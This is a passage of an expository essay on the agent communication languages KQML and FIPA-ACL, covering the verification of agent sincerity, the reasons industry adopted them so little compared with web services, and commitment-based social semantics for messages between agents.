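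Wooldridge's approach provides the missing link between program states and what an agent may say, but the verifier still needs the text of the programs. It also depends on synchronous messages, which KQML and FIPA-ACL do not require. After sending a message, an agent must wait until the receiver collects it. The sender can't change its own variables in the meantime, so anything it said about them is still true when the message arrives. In an open system, however, a competitor could keep an agent waiting indefinitely by refusing to collect a message. Wooldridge's axioms rule this out by requiring the receiver to collect every message, but nobody can force a competitor's program to obey them.

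### Languages with built-in beliefs

Another way to solve the grounding problem is to specify how agents are built. In the programming language AgentSpeak, an agent consists of a belief base, which is a set of simple facts, and a library of plans. Vieira, Wooldridge and colleagues drew on an earlier definition of what it means for such an agent to believe or intend something. They then wrote rules for how the agent's beliefs and goals change when it processes a message. Such rules, which describe a language by the steps its programs go through, are called an operational semantics.

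With these rules, a developer can work out exactly how an AgentSpeak agent will interpret a message it receives, but they are less useful for judging the sender. An agent sends a message whenever a plan it is carrying out contains an instruction to do so, and a programmer usually writes the plans. To check that the agent is sincere, someone would still have to compare its plans with its belief base.

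Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that, formally, their approach applies only to AgentSpeak agents. They give the example of an old program wrapped in new code so that it can exchange KQML or FIPA messages. Nobody can prove anything about this system's sincerity, because there is no definition of when the old program believes something. Companies would probably join an open system this way, since wrapping their stock-control or billing software is much cheaper than rewriting it in AgentSpeak.

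Wooldridge and colleagues did check the sender, using their own language, MABLE. It resembles the programming language C, but gives every agent data structures for its beliefs, desires and intentions. The developer writes a claim about the program, and a tool called a model checker goes through every possible run. The tool either confirms the claim or produces a run in which the claim is false.

In one test, an agent starts with the beliefs that a = 10, b = 2 and c = 5, picks one arbitrarily and informs a second agent of it. The model checker confirmed that whenever the first agent is about to inform the second that a = 10, it believes that a = 10. The researchers then deleted the line that gives the agent this belief and set the language to send messages without first checking the sender's beliefs, and the same check failed. The test covers only half of FIPA's precondition, since it leaves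 out what the sender thinks about the receiver's opinion, but it shows that a machine can check an agent's sincerity if the agent has explicit beliefs.

The same test illustrates Singh's objection. The deleted line only declares that the agent believes a = 10, and when the language doesn't check beliefs, nothing else in the agent's behaviour depends on it. The second agent receives the same message either way, so an outsider who sees only the messages can't tell the sincere version from the insincere one. The developer could make the insincere version compliant by putting the line back, which is not much harder than adding a comment that the program is correct.

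MABLE was also limited to finite, closed systems. Its programs can't take input from outside while they run, so the developer has to model the environment as another agent. For an open system, the developer would have to model every stranger's agent that might join. Checking was also slow, even for small systems. A version of the contract net with one manager and two bidders came to about 250 lines of code, and checking each of two properties took about six minutes on a PC with a 500 MHz processor. Computers are much faster now, but the number of possible states grows so quickly with program size that faster machines help only up to a point.

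A proof about a MABLE program also has to hold for the software that the owner runs. Wooldridge and colleagues suggested translating verified MABLE programs into Java automatically. They conceded that it would then be plausible, "if not entirely accurate", to claim that the resulting system respected FIPA's definitions. A customer would also need some assurance that the supplier had installed the translated program.

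### Relying on intuition

Labrou and colleagues doubted that the definitions had much influence on programmers. They wrote that if an agent has no explicit beliefs or intentions, its programmer will most likely follow an intuitive understanding of what each message means. They called conformance "as thorny as ever" and thought that, until someone resolved it, the semantics would matter much less in practice than it sounded. They expected programmers to be more disappointed by the lack of a standard way to register an agent or find other agents.

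Labrou and colleagues saw some promise in scripted conversations, such as auctions, because these shift attention from what happens inside an agent to the messages it sends. An outsider with a complete log can check whether a bid followed a call for bids. They did not present this as a test of conformance to the semantics, and it would be a weak one, since an agent can send every message in the right order and lie in all of them.

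Intuition is probably good enough within one research group, where a programmer who is unsure what a message means can ask a colleague, but it is a poor basis for settling a dispute between companies. Suppose a supplier's agent agrees to deliver a box and never does, and the customer complains. The customer's programmer understood agree as a promise, as most people would. The supplier's programmer replies that by FIPA's definition the message only informed the customer of an intention, and insists that the agent had that intention when it sent the message. FIPA's text supports the supplier's reading, but to apply it an auditor would have to find out what the agent had intended, which is the same difficulty as with Avi and the rain.

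## Why were KQML and FIPA-ACL so little adopted?

Researchers used KQML and FIPA-ACL widely, but few companies used either language as FIPA's founders had planned, to communicate with other companies' programs. The most likely reason is that few companies had agents that needed to deal with other companies' agents. Companies that wanted to link their systems could soon use web services, which were simpler and had far more industrial support. The messages' untestable definitions seem to have deterred few developers, since most ignored the definitions and used the messages anyway.

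### How far the languages spread

Labrou and colleagues describe several systems that used KQML in the late 1990s. The research consortium MCC used it in InfoSleuth, which combined information from different sources, and Boeing used it in KAoS, an infrastructure for building agents. Other groups applied it to planning and scheduling in factories. But each project used some variant of KQML, and after eight years of experiments the implementations generally could not exchange messages with each other.

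FIPA had commercial ambitions from the start. In April 1996, people from 26 companies in eight countries met in London to discuss setting it up, according to a press release by its first president (Chiariglione, 1996). When the first specifications came out in October 1997, FIPA (1997) called them a benchmark for interoperable products and announced "an important moment for the industry". By spring 1998, Labrou and colleagues knew of no published, deployed system that claimed to use FIPA-ACL. This is weak evidence of failure, because the specifications were only about six months old and FIPA was running field trials until that October.

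Use did grow afterwards. Poslad, a FIPA insider, puts FIPA's membership over the years at more than 60 organisations from more than 20 countries. His 2003 internet survey found 80 projects that reported using its specifications. Developers also wrote between ten and twenty toolkits, which spared programmers from implementing the specifications themselves. Five were open source, but only one of those, JADE, was still active by 2007.

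JADE is a Java framework for writing agents. Telecom Italia and the University of Parma started it in 1998, partly to check that FIPA's specifications did not contradict each other. *The First Twenty Years of Agent-Based Software Development with JADE* (Bergenti, Caire and colleagues, 2020), co-written by several JADE developers, describes its role in Agentcities, a project co-funded by the European Commission to build a worldwide open network of agents. By the end of the project, the network had more than 160 registered containers, the environments in which agents run. They came from more than ten kinds of platform, but over 75% of the active platforms ran JADE. Developers often judged whether a platform complied with FIPA's specifications by testing it with JADE. Because Agentcities was a publicly funded testbed, its size is better evidence of what researchers could connect than of what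 companies would pay for.

FIPA was slow to declare anything a full standard. Its list of standards, *Standard Status Specifications* (2001), was still empty in 2001. Under the rules in FIPA's *Standard Status* (2001), developers had to implement a specification successfully in more than one platform before it could become a standard. The library of communicative acts and the specification of the message format both became standards in December 2002. In March 2005 FIPA's members voted to join the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body that also issues standards, which accepted FIPA as a standards committee that June. On a home page with a copyright date of 2022, FIPA describes itself as "currently not active".

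### Dialects and missing services

KQML had no official body to maintain its specification, so each laboratory adapted the language to its own project. Stanford's Infomaster, for example, used a variant that allowed only KIF as the content language and dropped the separation between a message's content and the layer around it.

Labrou and colleagues thought the lack of an official specification had probably kept KQML out of many big projects. But they blamed the incompatible dialects mainly on "a lack of a real motivation", since no research group gained much by making its agents work with another group's. Many of the dialects differed only in small details of syntax or naming, which programmers could have reconciled if they had needed to. The dialects therefore look more like a result of low demand than a separate cause of it.

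FIPA's experience supports this view. FIPA did have an official body and a fixed specification. At meetings in 1999 and 2001, its members tested whether the JADE, FIPA-OS and ZEUS toolkits could work together, and Poslad reports that the core functions needed only minor changes. Agents from different makers could exchange messages, but most companies still had no use for them.

Developers also lacked shared libraries and services. According to Labrou and colleagues, using an agent language required a library for composing and sending messages, running services where agents could register and find each other, and code to act on each type of message. Only the last of these should have depended on the application, but every project also wrote its own library and its own services for naming, authentication and brokering. A new agent could not join an existing community just by sending a registration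 message. Labrou and colleagues complained that writing this code took time that developers could have spent on compelling applications.

FIPA's toolkits filled much of this gap by supplying a directory of agents and a service for managing their names. The directory was too limited for trading with strangers, because its entries had no place for a provider's competence or reliability. *FIPA The Foundation for Intelligent, Physical Agents* (Greenwood, 2004) also listed security as work in progress. These shortcomings might have put off a company that wanted to find suppliers through the network, but they mattered little to a team that had written all its own agents.

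### The rise of web services

KQML and FIPA-ACL developed outside the mainstream of internet technology. In 1999 Labrou and colleagues observed that no internet standards body had agent languages on its agenda and no major company had shown an interest in them. They suggested replacing KQML's Lisp-like syntax with XML, which was becoming common on the web. FIPA at first required messages to be carried over IIOP, an Object Management Group protocol that suited private networks but worked poorly through company firewalls. It later allowed other transports, including HTTP, the web's protocol.

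Around the same time, software companies began to promote web services, which are programs that other programs can call over the web. Greenwood, Lyell and colleagues (2007), in *The IEEE FIPA Approach to Integrating Software Agents and Web Services*, described them as a mainstream technology in business. They covered much of the same ground as FIPA's specifications:

| Task | Web services | FIPA |
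|---|---|---|
| Describe a service | WSDL, a machine-readable description of the calls it accepts | An entry in the agent directory |
| Find a service | UDDI, a directory of services | The same agent directory |
| Send a message | SOAP, an XML format usually sent over HTTP | FIPA-ACL, with a choice of 22 communicative acts |
| Define what the message means | Left to the developers | Beliefs and intentions of the sender |

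Greenwood and colleagues summarise why industry preferred web services, according to Soto, a researcher at the German research centre DFKI. Soto thought that FIPA's systems had too narrow a range of uses and were much more complex. Web services standardised the low-level details of communication between simple programs, whereas FIPA tried to standardise how intelligent agents interact, based on their beliefs and intentions. A company with a stock-control program had an obvious use for web services, but it probably had no intelligent agents.

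Several groups built gateways between agents and web services. With the JADE gateway, an agent looks up a web service in the agent directory and sends its request to a gateway agent, which translates the request into SOAP, calls the service and translates any response back into FIPA-ACL. Greenwood and colleagues concluded that such a gateway needed to support only two of the 22 acts in FIPA's library, request and inform, because a basic web service only accepts a call and may return a result.

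Poslad defends FIPA's larger set of message types. He points out that refuse, failure and not-understood have the same use in every application, whereas each web protocol has its own response codes, so a program that combines several services has to translate between them. He concedes that a small set makes confusion between overlapping messages less likely. Much of the web works with two kinds of message, and SQL databases use four basic operations.

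Competition from web services can explain why FIPA-ACL did not catch on in industry after 2000, but it can't explain KQML's limited use in the 1990s. FIPA's distance from web technology probably mattered less than its lack of backing from large companies. Ciortea, Mayer and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Decade in Hindsight* that FIPA's agents used the web only to carry messages, and so missed the advantages of its links and existing infrastructure. They add that SOAP treated the web in the same way, yet companies adopted it widely.

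### The cost of a shared vocabulary

Two companies that use the same message format still have to agree on what the words in the messages mean. A price, as in the IBM example, can be a report or an offer. In an auction, it can also be the latest bid, which the next bidder has to exceed, as Singh pointed out in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), a collection of position statements by nine researchers. He concluded that each community of users would have to define its own messages.

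FIPA left this work to the users. Bergenti and colleagues describe its ontologies as "just tags" on messages, which each agent is responsible for using properly. JADE goes a little further and lets programmers define the structure of the terms in a message. In one of its standard teaching examples, buyer agents ask music shops for the price of a book or DVD. Bergenti and colleagues print a version of the ontology that defines an item by its title and its price, which is a number. The definition doesn't specify the currency or whether the price includes delivery. Students who write both agents can settle these questions themselves, but two companies would have to negotiate them.

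Poslad expected in 2007 that it would take at least a decade before organisations widely exchanged data with agreed meanings. Most business standards of the time specified only the form of messages, so users of web services had the same problem. They avoided much of the work because they didn't try to make the meanings machine-readable. As Ciortea and colleagues note, developers connected web services by hand. A programmer read the provider's documentation, worked out what "price" meant there and wrote the code accordingly.

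For a company with a few regular partners, this was probably cheaper than agreeing on a formal ontology. An ontology is more valuable when an agent must deal with many partners its programmer has never heard of, and few agents had to in the early 2000s.

### Little demand for agents that talk to strangers

Ciortea and colleagues argue that early agent systems on the web did not spread mainly because they lacked practical uses and because researchers had tried to combine agents with web technology before either was ready. Web systems, they write, "flourished just fine" without agents. They also cite a 2007 exchange in which James Hendler, who helped originate the plan for a machine-readable web, asked where the intelligent agents were. Peter McBurney and Michael Luck answered that the most compelling uses would always be in dealings between businesses, where most consumers would not see them.

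The most impressive use of JADE was indeed out of consumers' sight, but it was inside a single business. Telecom Italia built a system called WANTS to manage the lines that connect its network to customers' premises. By 2020 these lines served more than 4 million modems and generated an average of 300 events per second. Some agents maintain an up-to-date representation of each piece of equipment. Others monitor local performance and carry out tasks together, following workflows sent by manager agents. Bergenti and colleagues report that WANTS has been in daily use for more than a decade and consider it competitive with major vendors' software.

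Telecom Italia's WANTS is strong evidence against the idea that agents were too slow or unreliable for serious work, but much weaker evidence for an open language. The company usually bought software of this kind, but it built WANTS itself, partly to keep knowledge of its network in-house. If one of its agents sent a wrong message, its engineers could read that agent's code. Rival telephone companies bargaining through agents, as FIPA's founders had planned, could not have read the code of each other's agents.

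JADE has also remained popular in research. Bergenti and colleagues found more than 1,100 computer science papers since 2000 that mentioned both JADE and agents in their titles, abstracts or keywords, including more than 60 a year over the last decade of that period. *Comparison of Multi-Agent Platform Usability for Industrial-Grade Applications* (Wrona, Ganzha and colleagues, 2024) reports a Google Scholar search that returned 3,270 works since 2020. These are counts of publications, many of which may be about small experiments, but they show that FIPA's specifications did not disappear after 2005.

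Wrona and colleagues nevertheless conclude that industry still rarely uses agents. They cite a survey from roughly a decade earlier of 152 applications, of which only 89 were confirmed to be active. Academic institutions had initiated 61% of the applications. Only 46 had reached the top two levels of a nine-level scale of technological readiness, as commercial software normally must. Such surveys may miss some commercial systems, since several companies sell agent-based products without advertising them as such. In a 2015 study, 68% of respondents thought industrial agents were mature enough for production, but most respondents were academics and 80% had worked with agents for at least four years.

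Wrona and colleagues mainly blame the tools for the low adoption. Companies expect to test, update and monitor their software continuously, and agent platforms often fall short. Researchers have little reason to improve them, because a prototype is enough for an experiment or a paper. Few companies use agents because the tools are poor, and this low use in turn keeps the tools from improving.

This account is plausible, but it concerns agent platforms in general, not KQML and FIPA-ACL in particular. It also doesn't establish whether immature tools or low demand came first. Web services started with immature tools too, but software vendors improved them because customers were waiting. Agents that negotiate with strangers had no comparable customers, so low demand is probably the more basic cause.

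### Were the definitions an obstacle?

Programmers could use FIPA's messages without its theory of beliefs and intentions, and most did. Chopra and colleagues point out that JADE provides message types based on FIPA's acts but doesn't implement their semantics. When a JADE agent sends an inform message, nothing in the framework checks whether the agent believes the content. Chopra and colleagues presume that JADE omits the semantics because a semantics of mental states is difficult to implement in practice.

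According to Poslad, developers instead took a message's meaning from its place in the conversation, so a propose message after a call for proposals counted as a bid. An agent could take part in an auction by following the steps for its role, without representing what the other agents believed.

The semantics could be implemented, at least in part. Louis and Martinez wrote an extension to JADE that interprets messages by updating an agent's beliefs. It handled the transfer of beliefs but not of intentions, although they thought intentions would be easy to add. They could have built it on an existing reasoning engine for FIPA's kind of logic, but most such engines were not publicly available. Few developers seem to have needed the extension enough to change their habits.

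FIPA required working implementations in more than one platform before the communicative act library could become a standard, and the library's formal definitions were binding. Since the leading platform did not implement those definitions, FIPA most likely accepted the successful exchange of messages as sufficient.

The best early evidence of what developers thought comes from FACTS, a European project that tested FIPA's specifications between 1998 and 2000. The project's entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, starts from the premise that many issues were "too poorly understood for reliable, well-specified standards". The participants built applications for personal travel, electronic trading and audio-visual broadcasting.

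According to Poslad, the team that built the travel application found that FIPA's model reduced the work of making programs interoperate. They considered the communicative acts intuitive and adequate for most purposes. They complained about practical matters, such as incompatibilities between vendors' versions of IIOP. They also noted that mainstream software developers were unfamiliar with ontologies and agent languages.

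The broadcasting team was more critical of the semantics. Poslad reports that conventional developers found them complex and often could not tell intentions from desires when programming. The team also had trouble with agents that delayed their replies, because the sender could not tell what had happened. FIPA later extended the message format to include a time limit for replies. The team benefited most from the interaction protocols. Charlton, Cattoni and colleagues (2000) singled these out as useful and powerful in *Evaluating the FIPA standards and their role in achieving cooperation*. They found that the protocols did not capture everything that cooperating agents need, but considered them a starting point.

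Another project, MARINER, used FIPA's specifications to control the load on telephone networks. Its researchers could not tell whether the semantics was guidance for developers or a set of conditions that agents had to satisfy. They also wanted FIPA to focus on protocols, because a message's meaning depends on its context.

The definitions therefore caused confusion and some wasted effort, but developers could easily work around them. Two comparisons also suggest that the definitions were not the main obstacle to adoption. Companies adopted basic web services even though these had no formal account of what messages meant. Several researchers had also proposed definitions based on public commitments, which an outsider can check. If untestable definitions had been the main problem, these alternatives should have done better, but in 2011 Chopra and colleagues still described the impact of such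 work as "somewhat muted". They attributed much of this to a lack of software tools.

Both comparisons have limits. A company that calls a partner's web service usually has a contract with the partner and a contact for complaints, so it depends less on the exact meaning of each message. Agents that trade with strangers would depend on it more. The record can't show whether a testable language would have encouraged such trade, because the other obstacles were present at the same time.

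Ignoring the definitions would also make logs harder to audit. Singh observes that programmers often use a single act, such as FIPA's inform or KQML's tell, for every message. If a log contains only inform messages, the label doesn't help an auditor distinguish a firm offer from a report of yesterday's price.

### FIPA's call for alternatives

In about 2001 or 2002, FIPA called for papers on agent languages that used external, publicly accessible facts instead of focusing on the mental states of individual agents, as Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis recall in the collection by Chopra and colleagues. Jones and Marco Colombetti were among those who responded. Jones proposed defining messages by public conventions and argued that this was closer to how engineers actually designed communicating agents.

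By this account, some key members of FIPA were enthusiastic, but FIPA decided not to follow up and later made the mentalistic version its standard. One of the disappointed proposers gave the account roughly a decade after the event, without a reason for FIPA's decision. Jones and Artikis also write that the standard followed "a few years later", but FIPA approved the library in December 2002, probably within about a year of the call.

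Other sources support parts of the story. Poslad, who was not defending a proposal of his own, writes that in the early 2000s FIPA discussed a semantics based on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, but that the idea did not become a specification. An undated issue of FIPA's newsletter, *Inform!*, reports that a committee on semantics planned a white paper and "a call for input and discussion". In 2004, Greenwood still listed a semantic framework as ongoing work.

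FIPA may have hesitated because it had just finished a long process of stabilising its specifications. Poslad mentions the risk that later changes would be incompatible with the existing specifications. For most programs this risk was probably small, since toolkits such as JADE did not implement the semantics and could have kept the same message format. But developers who ignored the definitions also had little reason to press for new ones.

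## What did the critics put in place of beliefs and intentions?

Most of the critics proposed defining messages by the commitments they create between sender and receiver, an approach called social semantics. For example, a bookseller's agent that offers a book for $12 becomes committed to delivering the book if the customer pays, whatever the agent believes or intends. An outsider with the messages and some evidence of payment and delivery can judge whether the agent met this commitment without seeing its code. Few companies adopted social semantics, although by 2011 a group of leading researchers agreed on the general approach. They disagreed about whether commitments could explain every kind of message.

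### Commitments

A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, an antecedent and a consequent, and researchers write it as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent comes to hold. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, use the example of a bookseller called Bookie, who offers Alice a copy of *Beating the Odds* for $12. His offer creates this commitment:

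C(Bookie, Alice, $12 paid, book delivered)

Alice's payment makes the antecedent true and detaches the commitment, which means Bookie now owes her the book unconditionally. Delivering the book discharges the commitment, even if Alice has not yet paid, because Bookie has done what he promised.

Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, add two cases in which Bookie never delivers the book. If Alice has paid, he has violated the commitment. If she never pays, the commitment expires and nobody is at fault. An auditor can't observe that something will never happen, so in practice the consequent needs a deadline, such as "book delivered by 3 p.m. on Friday". The agreement in FIPA's library to deliver a box had no deadline, and rewriting it as a commitment would not have added one.

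The two parties can also change a commitment by sending further messages:

| Operation | Who performs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | Bookie offers Alice the book for $12. |
| Cancel | Debtor | Bookie withdraws the offer. |
| Release | Creditor | Alice rejects the offer. |
| Delegate | Debtor | Bookie passes the job to another bookseller, Charlie. |
| Assign | Creditor | Alice passes her claim to Bob. |

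Bookie can cancel without Alice's consent. If cancelling let him keep both the money and the book, the commitment would be worthless. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh therefore counts an agent as compliant only if it discharges every commitment that becomes detached. He also attaches an organisation to each commitment. For example, the eBay marketplace can penalise a seller who doesn't ship the goods.

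Researchers have defined delegation in more than one way. In Yolum and Singh (2002), *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, Charlie replaces Bookie as the debtor. In the 2009 version, Bookie stays committed after delegating unless he also cancels, and Charlie joins him as a debtor only by sending Alice a message himself. An auditor investigating a missing book would need to know which version the parties used, because under the 2002 version Alice no longer has a claim against Bookie.

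Commitments don't depend on what anyone intends. Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to all 120 passengers, although it can't have the goal of boarding them all. It expects some not to turn up and compensates anyone it leaves behind. An auditor checking commitments only needs to know who had a ticket and who got on the plane, whereas under FIPA's definitions the auditor would have to ask which passengers the airline had intended to carry.

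### A purchase, message by message

Chopra and Singh define five messages for a purchase. An offer creates the seller's commitment to deliver if paid. An acceptance creates the buyer's commitment to pay if the book is delivered, written C(Alice, Bookie, book delivered, $12 paid). A rejection releases the seller. The last two messages, deliver and pay, record that the book or the money has been handed over. The table shows what each party owes after each message, for three different orders of the messages.

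| Order | Message | What Bookie owes | What Alice owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance first | offer | The book, if she pays | Nothing |
| | accept | The book, if she pays | $12, if he delivers |
| | pay | The book | Nothing |
| | deliver | Nothing | Nothing |
| Payment before acceptance | offer | The book, if she pays | Nothing |
| | pay | The book | Nothing |
| | deliver | Nothing | Nothing |
| Delivery before acceptance | offer | The book, if she pays | Nothing |
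| | deliver | Nothing | Nothing |
| | accept | Nothing | $12 |
| | pay | Nothing | Nothing |

If Alice pays straight after the offer, she doesn't need to accept it. Her payment alone obliges Bookie to deliver the book, and accepting afterwards creates no new debt because she has already paid. If Bookie delivers first, he takes a risk, because Alice owes him nothing until she accepts. Software companies take a similar risk when they offer free trials.

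The first order has a gap. After Alice accepts, each party has only promised to act if the other acts first. If both wait, neither has broken a commitment, even though most people would say they have a deal. A designer can close the gap by making Bookie's commitment depend on Alice's promise to pay instead of the payment itself, so that delivery is due once she accepts.

The definitions also depend on the parties reporting the facts truthfully. When Bookie sends the "deliver" message, the commitment counts as discharged, whether or not he posted the book. Under social semantics, an auditor doesn't have to find out what Bookie believed, but someone still has to check whether the book arrived.

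### Why a fixed script is too strict

Designers of network protocols usually specify a conversation as a finite state machine, a diagram of the permitted states and the messages that lead from one to the next. Yolum and Singh use NetBill, a protocol for selling software and documents over the internet, to show the drawbacks of this approach. In their simplified version, the customer requests a quote, the merchant sends one, and the customer accepts. The merchant then sends the encrypted goods, the customer sends an electronic payment order, and the merchant replies with a receipt containing the decryption key.

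This script rules out several sensible ways of doing business. A merchant can't advertise by sending an unrequested quote, or send out trial copies. A customer who is in a hurry or trusts the merchant can't accept before hearing the price, and no customer can have a bank make the payment directly. An auditor who compared the log with the script would report a fault in each case, though nobody had been wronged. A designer could add the missing paths one at a time, but would have to foresee all of them, and the diagram would soon become unmanageable.

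Yolum and Singh instead specify only what each message does to the facts and commitments. They use the event calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after a series of events. In their version, for example, sending the goods creates a commitment to send the receipt if the customer pays. A merchant can therefore begin with the goods:

1. The merchant sends the encrypted goods and becomes committed to sending the receipt if the customer pays.
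2. The customer pays, so the merchant now owes the receipt unconditionally.
3. The merchant sends the receipt, and no commitments remain.

The customer was never committed to paying, but could not use the goods without the key. Any order of messages is acceptable as long as no unconditional commitment remains at the end. If one remains, its debtor has failed to comply.

Agents can also use these rules to plan. Yolum and Singh asked a planning program how to reach a state where the merchant has sent the goods and the customer is committed to paying. It found the standard sequence of quote, acceptance and goods, and a shorter one in which the customer accepts without a quote.

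Many agents can't reason with logical formulas while they run. For these agents, Yolum and Singh give a procedure in *Commitment Machines* that turns the rules into a finite state machine in advance. They prove that the machine never allows a conversation the rules forbid and, with some further restrictions, that it allows every conversation the rules permit. Such a machine is often too large to design by hand, but a simple program can follow it.

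The freedom has drawbacks. Jamal Bentahar, one of the nine researchers in the collection by Chopra and colleagues, argued that listing every state a commitment protocol can reach is intractable. He suggested specifying what agents must not do, since that list is usually much shorter. He also pointed out that an agent can honour all its commitments by improper means. A merchant who delivers stolen software on time has met every commitment, so an auditor who checks only commitments would miss the offence.

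### What an assertion commits its sender to

Offers and promises fit this scheme easily because they concern what the sender will do. An assertion such as "it is raining" doesn't promise any action, so it needs a different kind of commitment. Singh distinguishes practical commitments, in which the debtor undertakes to bring something about, from dialectical commitments, in which the debtor stakes a claim that something is true. An agent can stake a claim it doesn't believe, as a lawyer can in court.

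In his social semantics, Singh built on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that speakers implicitly claim three things whenever they speak: that what they say is true, that they are sincere, and that they are justified in saying it. Singh turned each claim into a commitment. If Avi informs Bob that it is raining, Avi is committed to Bob that it is raining and that Avi believes so. Avi is also committed to the group in which they communicate that it has reason to know. Leaving aside sincerity, the commitments for three common messages are:

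| Message from x to y | Commitment about the content | Commitment to the group |
|---|---|---|
| x informs y that p | x is committed to y that p is true. | x has reason to know that p. |
| x promises y that p | x is committed to y that p will come about. | If x promises p, x can make it happen. |
| x requests p from y | y is committed to x that p will come about. | y has already agreed to accept such requests. |

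In his commentary, Singh describes the receiver's commitment after a request only as something the sender expects, although the entry for requests seems to let anyone commit anyone else. The commitment takes effect if the receiver has already agreed to honour such requests, as a supplier might with a regular customer. Otherwise, the receiver has to accept the request first.

The three claims also differ in how an outsider can check them. Bob can challenge the claim that it is raining by looking at the weather. An authority the group recognises, such as a marketplace operator, can judge whether Avi had reason to know. Avi's sincerity is as hard to check as before, so Singh kept that claim in the theory but meant designers to build and test protocols with the other two.

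Under this approach, an auditor would count an honest mistake as a violation, although FIPA's definition of inform allows it. If a faulty sensor leads Avi to tell Bob that it is raining on a dry day, Avi has broken its commitment to Bob. If Avi says it is raining while believing it is dry, it still keeps the commitment as long as it is in fact raining. This is a crude standard of honesty, but people who rely on a weather service probably care more about its accuracy than its sincerity.

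Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti also treat the effect of a message as a new commitment between speaker and hearer. As they explain in the collection by Chopra and colleagues, they write the commitment's content as a statement that becomes true or false over a fixed period. A claim about yesterday's share price and a promise to deliver by Friday therefore have the same form and differ mainly in their dates. The fixed period gives the auditor a deadline, which a bare commitment lacks, although Fornara and Colombetti admit that separating promises from assertions cleanly is still an open problem.

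They also specify who has the power to perform certain acts. The message "the auction is open" opens an auction only if the sender has the role of auctioneer. A commitment alone can't express this, because a bystander who sends the same message fails to open the auction without breaking any promise.

### Conventions instead of commitments

Andrew Jones, whose proposal FIPA had declined to pursue, thought that an account of communication should start with conventions rather than commitments. In his joint statement with Alexander Artikis in the same collection, he argued that communication depends on conventions, the shared rules by which a signal counts as an assertion, a promise or a bid. He put commitments second because they are created by some of the acts that conventions make possible, such as promising and ordering.

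The disagreement is about what is wrong with a false assertion. Jones and Artikis accept that what an agent asserts ought in some sense to be true, but they compare this "ought" to a cook's remark that the meat ought to be ready because it has been in the oven for 90 minutes. The cook means that the meat will be ready if everything has worked as it should, not that the meat has a duty to be ready. Likewise, a convention specifies what would be the case if an assertion worked as a reliable indicator. For Jones and Artikis, Avi's false weather report is like the reading of a broken thermometer, and whether Avi also owed Bob an accurate report is a separate question.

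Singh replied that they had considered only practical commitments and overlooked dialectical ones. He added that a convention can itself be a set of commitments, since agents join a language community by committing to its conventions. In his essay on commitments, for example, a merchant and a customer are both committed to the rule that a price quote is an offer, while stockbrokers and traders are committed to the rule that it is only a report.

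Singh's reply does not fully answer the objection. If agents adopt conventions by committing to them, they presumably commit through an earlier message or act, which itself needs a convention to count as a commitment. Jones and Artikis wrote that they could not see how commitment could be the key to explaining convention, and this circularity may be part of what troubled them. Fornara and Colombetti took a middle position that is probably enough for designers, in which conventions determine which commitments each message creates.

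Under both accounts, an outsider can check Avi's report against the weather. The choice between them mainly affects when Bob can blame Avi for a false report. Under Singh's, a false report is itself a breach towards Bob, while under Jones's, Bob has a complaint only if there is a further rule, such as a contract for weather data.

### Agreement among nine researchers

Jones, Singh and the others wrote these statements for a joint exercise that began in May 2009. Each contributor read the others' statements and then added a rejoinder. The 2011 version by Chopra and colleagues appeared in a journal in 2013. In it, all nine contributors agreed that the meaning of messages in open systems must be based on social concepts, not mental ones. Singh remarked that this view had once been heresy. The contributors also agreed that FIPA's semantics was unsuitable for specifying protocols in open settings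 and that commitment was an important concept for defining messages.

The agreement is less striking than it sounds, because several of the nine had spent a decade developing alternatives to FIPA's semantics and none had helped to build Arcol. It was also limited, since Bentahar thought that beliefs and intentions still helped to explain how an agent decides what to say. Jones and Artikis doubted that commitments were enough for voting or formal argument, where it also matters who has the power or the right to act.

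Frank Dignum made a more basic objection. He accepted that outsiders can determine which commitments a message creates, but thought this only shifted the problem, because nobody had defined how an agent's commitments relate to what it does. Alice can prove that Bookie owes her a book and still have no reason to expect Bookie to deliver it. Dignum suggested that an institution could regulate agents according to their commitments, but the agents would first have to know about the institution and accept it.

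Chopra replied that commitments were meant to set a standard for behaviour, not to predict or control it. An agent that falls short of the standard has failed to comply. Whether it then faces a penalty, a warning or nothing matters in practice, but a penalty only makes sense if someone has broken a standard.

Chopra's answer is enough for an auditor, who only has to decide whether Bookie delivered, but it is less helpful to Alice, who has to decide whether to send $12 to a stranger. In his rejoinder, Dignum wrote that a broken commitment should trigger some reaction from the other agents or their environment. He and Chopra could both be right, since a marketplace that expels sellers for not delivering needs both a definition of delivery and the power to expel them.

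Dignum also thought the extra flexibility was justified in open systems whose environment changes, but certainly not in every application. Agents that choose their messages freely need precise definitions and more computation, whereas two programs that follow a fixed script need very little shared meaning.

### Messages that cross in transit

A commitment exists between two parties, but each has to work it out from the messages it has seen. Messages take time to arrive, so the parties may see them in different orders. Chopra and Singh showed that honest agents with identical definitions can then disagree about what they owe each other.

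Suppose Bookie offers Alice the book and she sends $12, but Bookie cancels the offer before the payment arrives. Alice receives the cancellation after she has paid, so she concludes that it came too late and that Bookie owes her the book. Bookie receives the payment after he has cancelled, so he concludes that it came too late and that he owes her nothing. Both have applied the rules correctly to the messages in the order they saw them.

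One remedy is to make each party wait for an acknowledgement before a change takes effect. Chopra and Singh rejected this because Bookie would need Alice's approval to cancel, and an independent agent should not have to wait for a competitor's permission. They proposed instead that the parties agree in advance whether payment or cancellation has priority. If payment has priority, Bookie must send a new message that commits him unconditionally to delivering the book. If cancellation has priority, Alice must release him. The rules for commitments alone don't determine what happens to her $12, so the parties would also need a commitment to refund it.

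Repeated offers cause a similar problem. Bookie hears nothing from Alice and sends his offer again while her rejection of the first one is on its way. Alice receives the repeated offer after sending her rejection and thinks the offer is open, while Bookie receives the rejection after repeating his offer and thinks it is closed. Under Chopra and Singh's rules, repeating an offer has no effect, so the rejection stands. To make the same offer again, Bookie has to give the payment and the book a new identification number.

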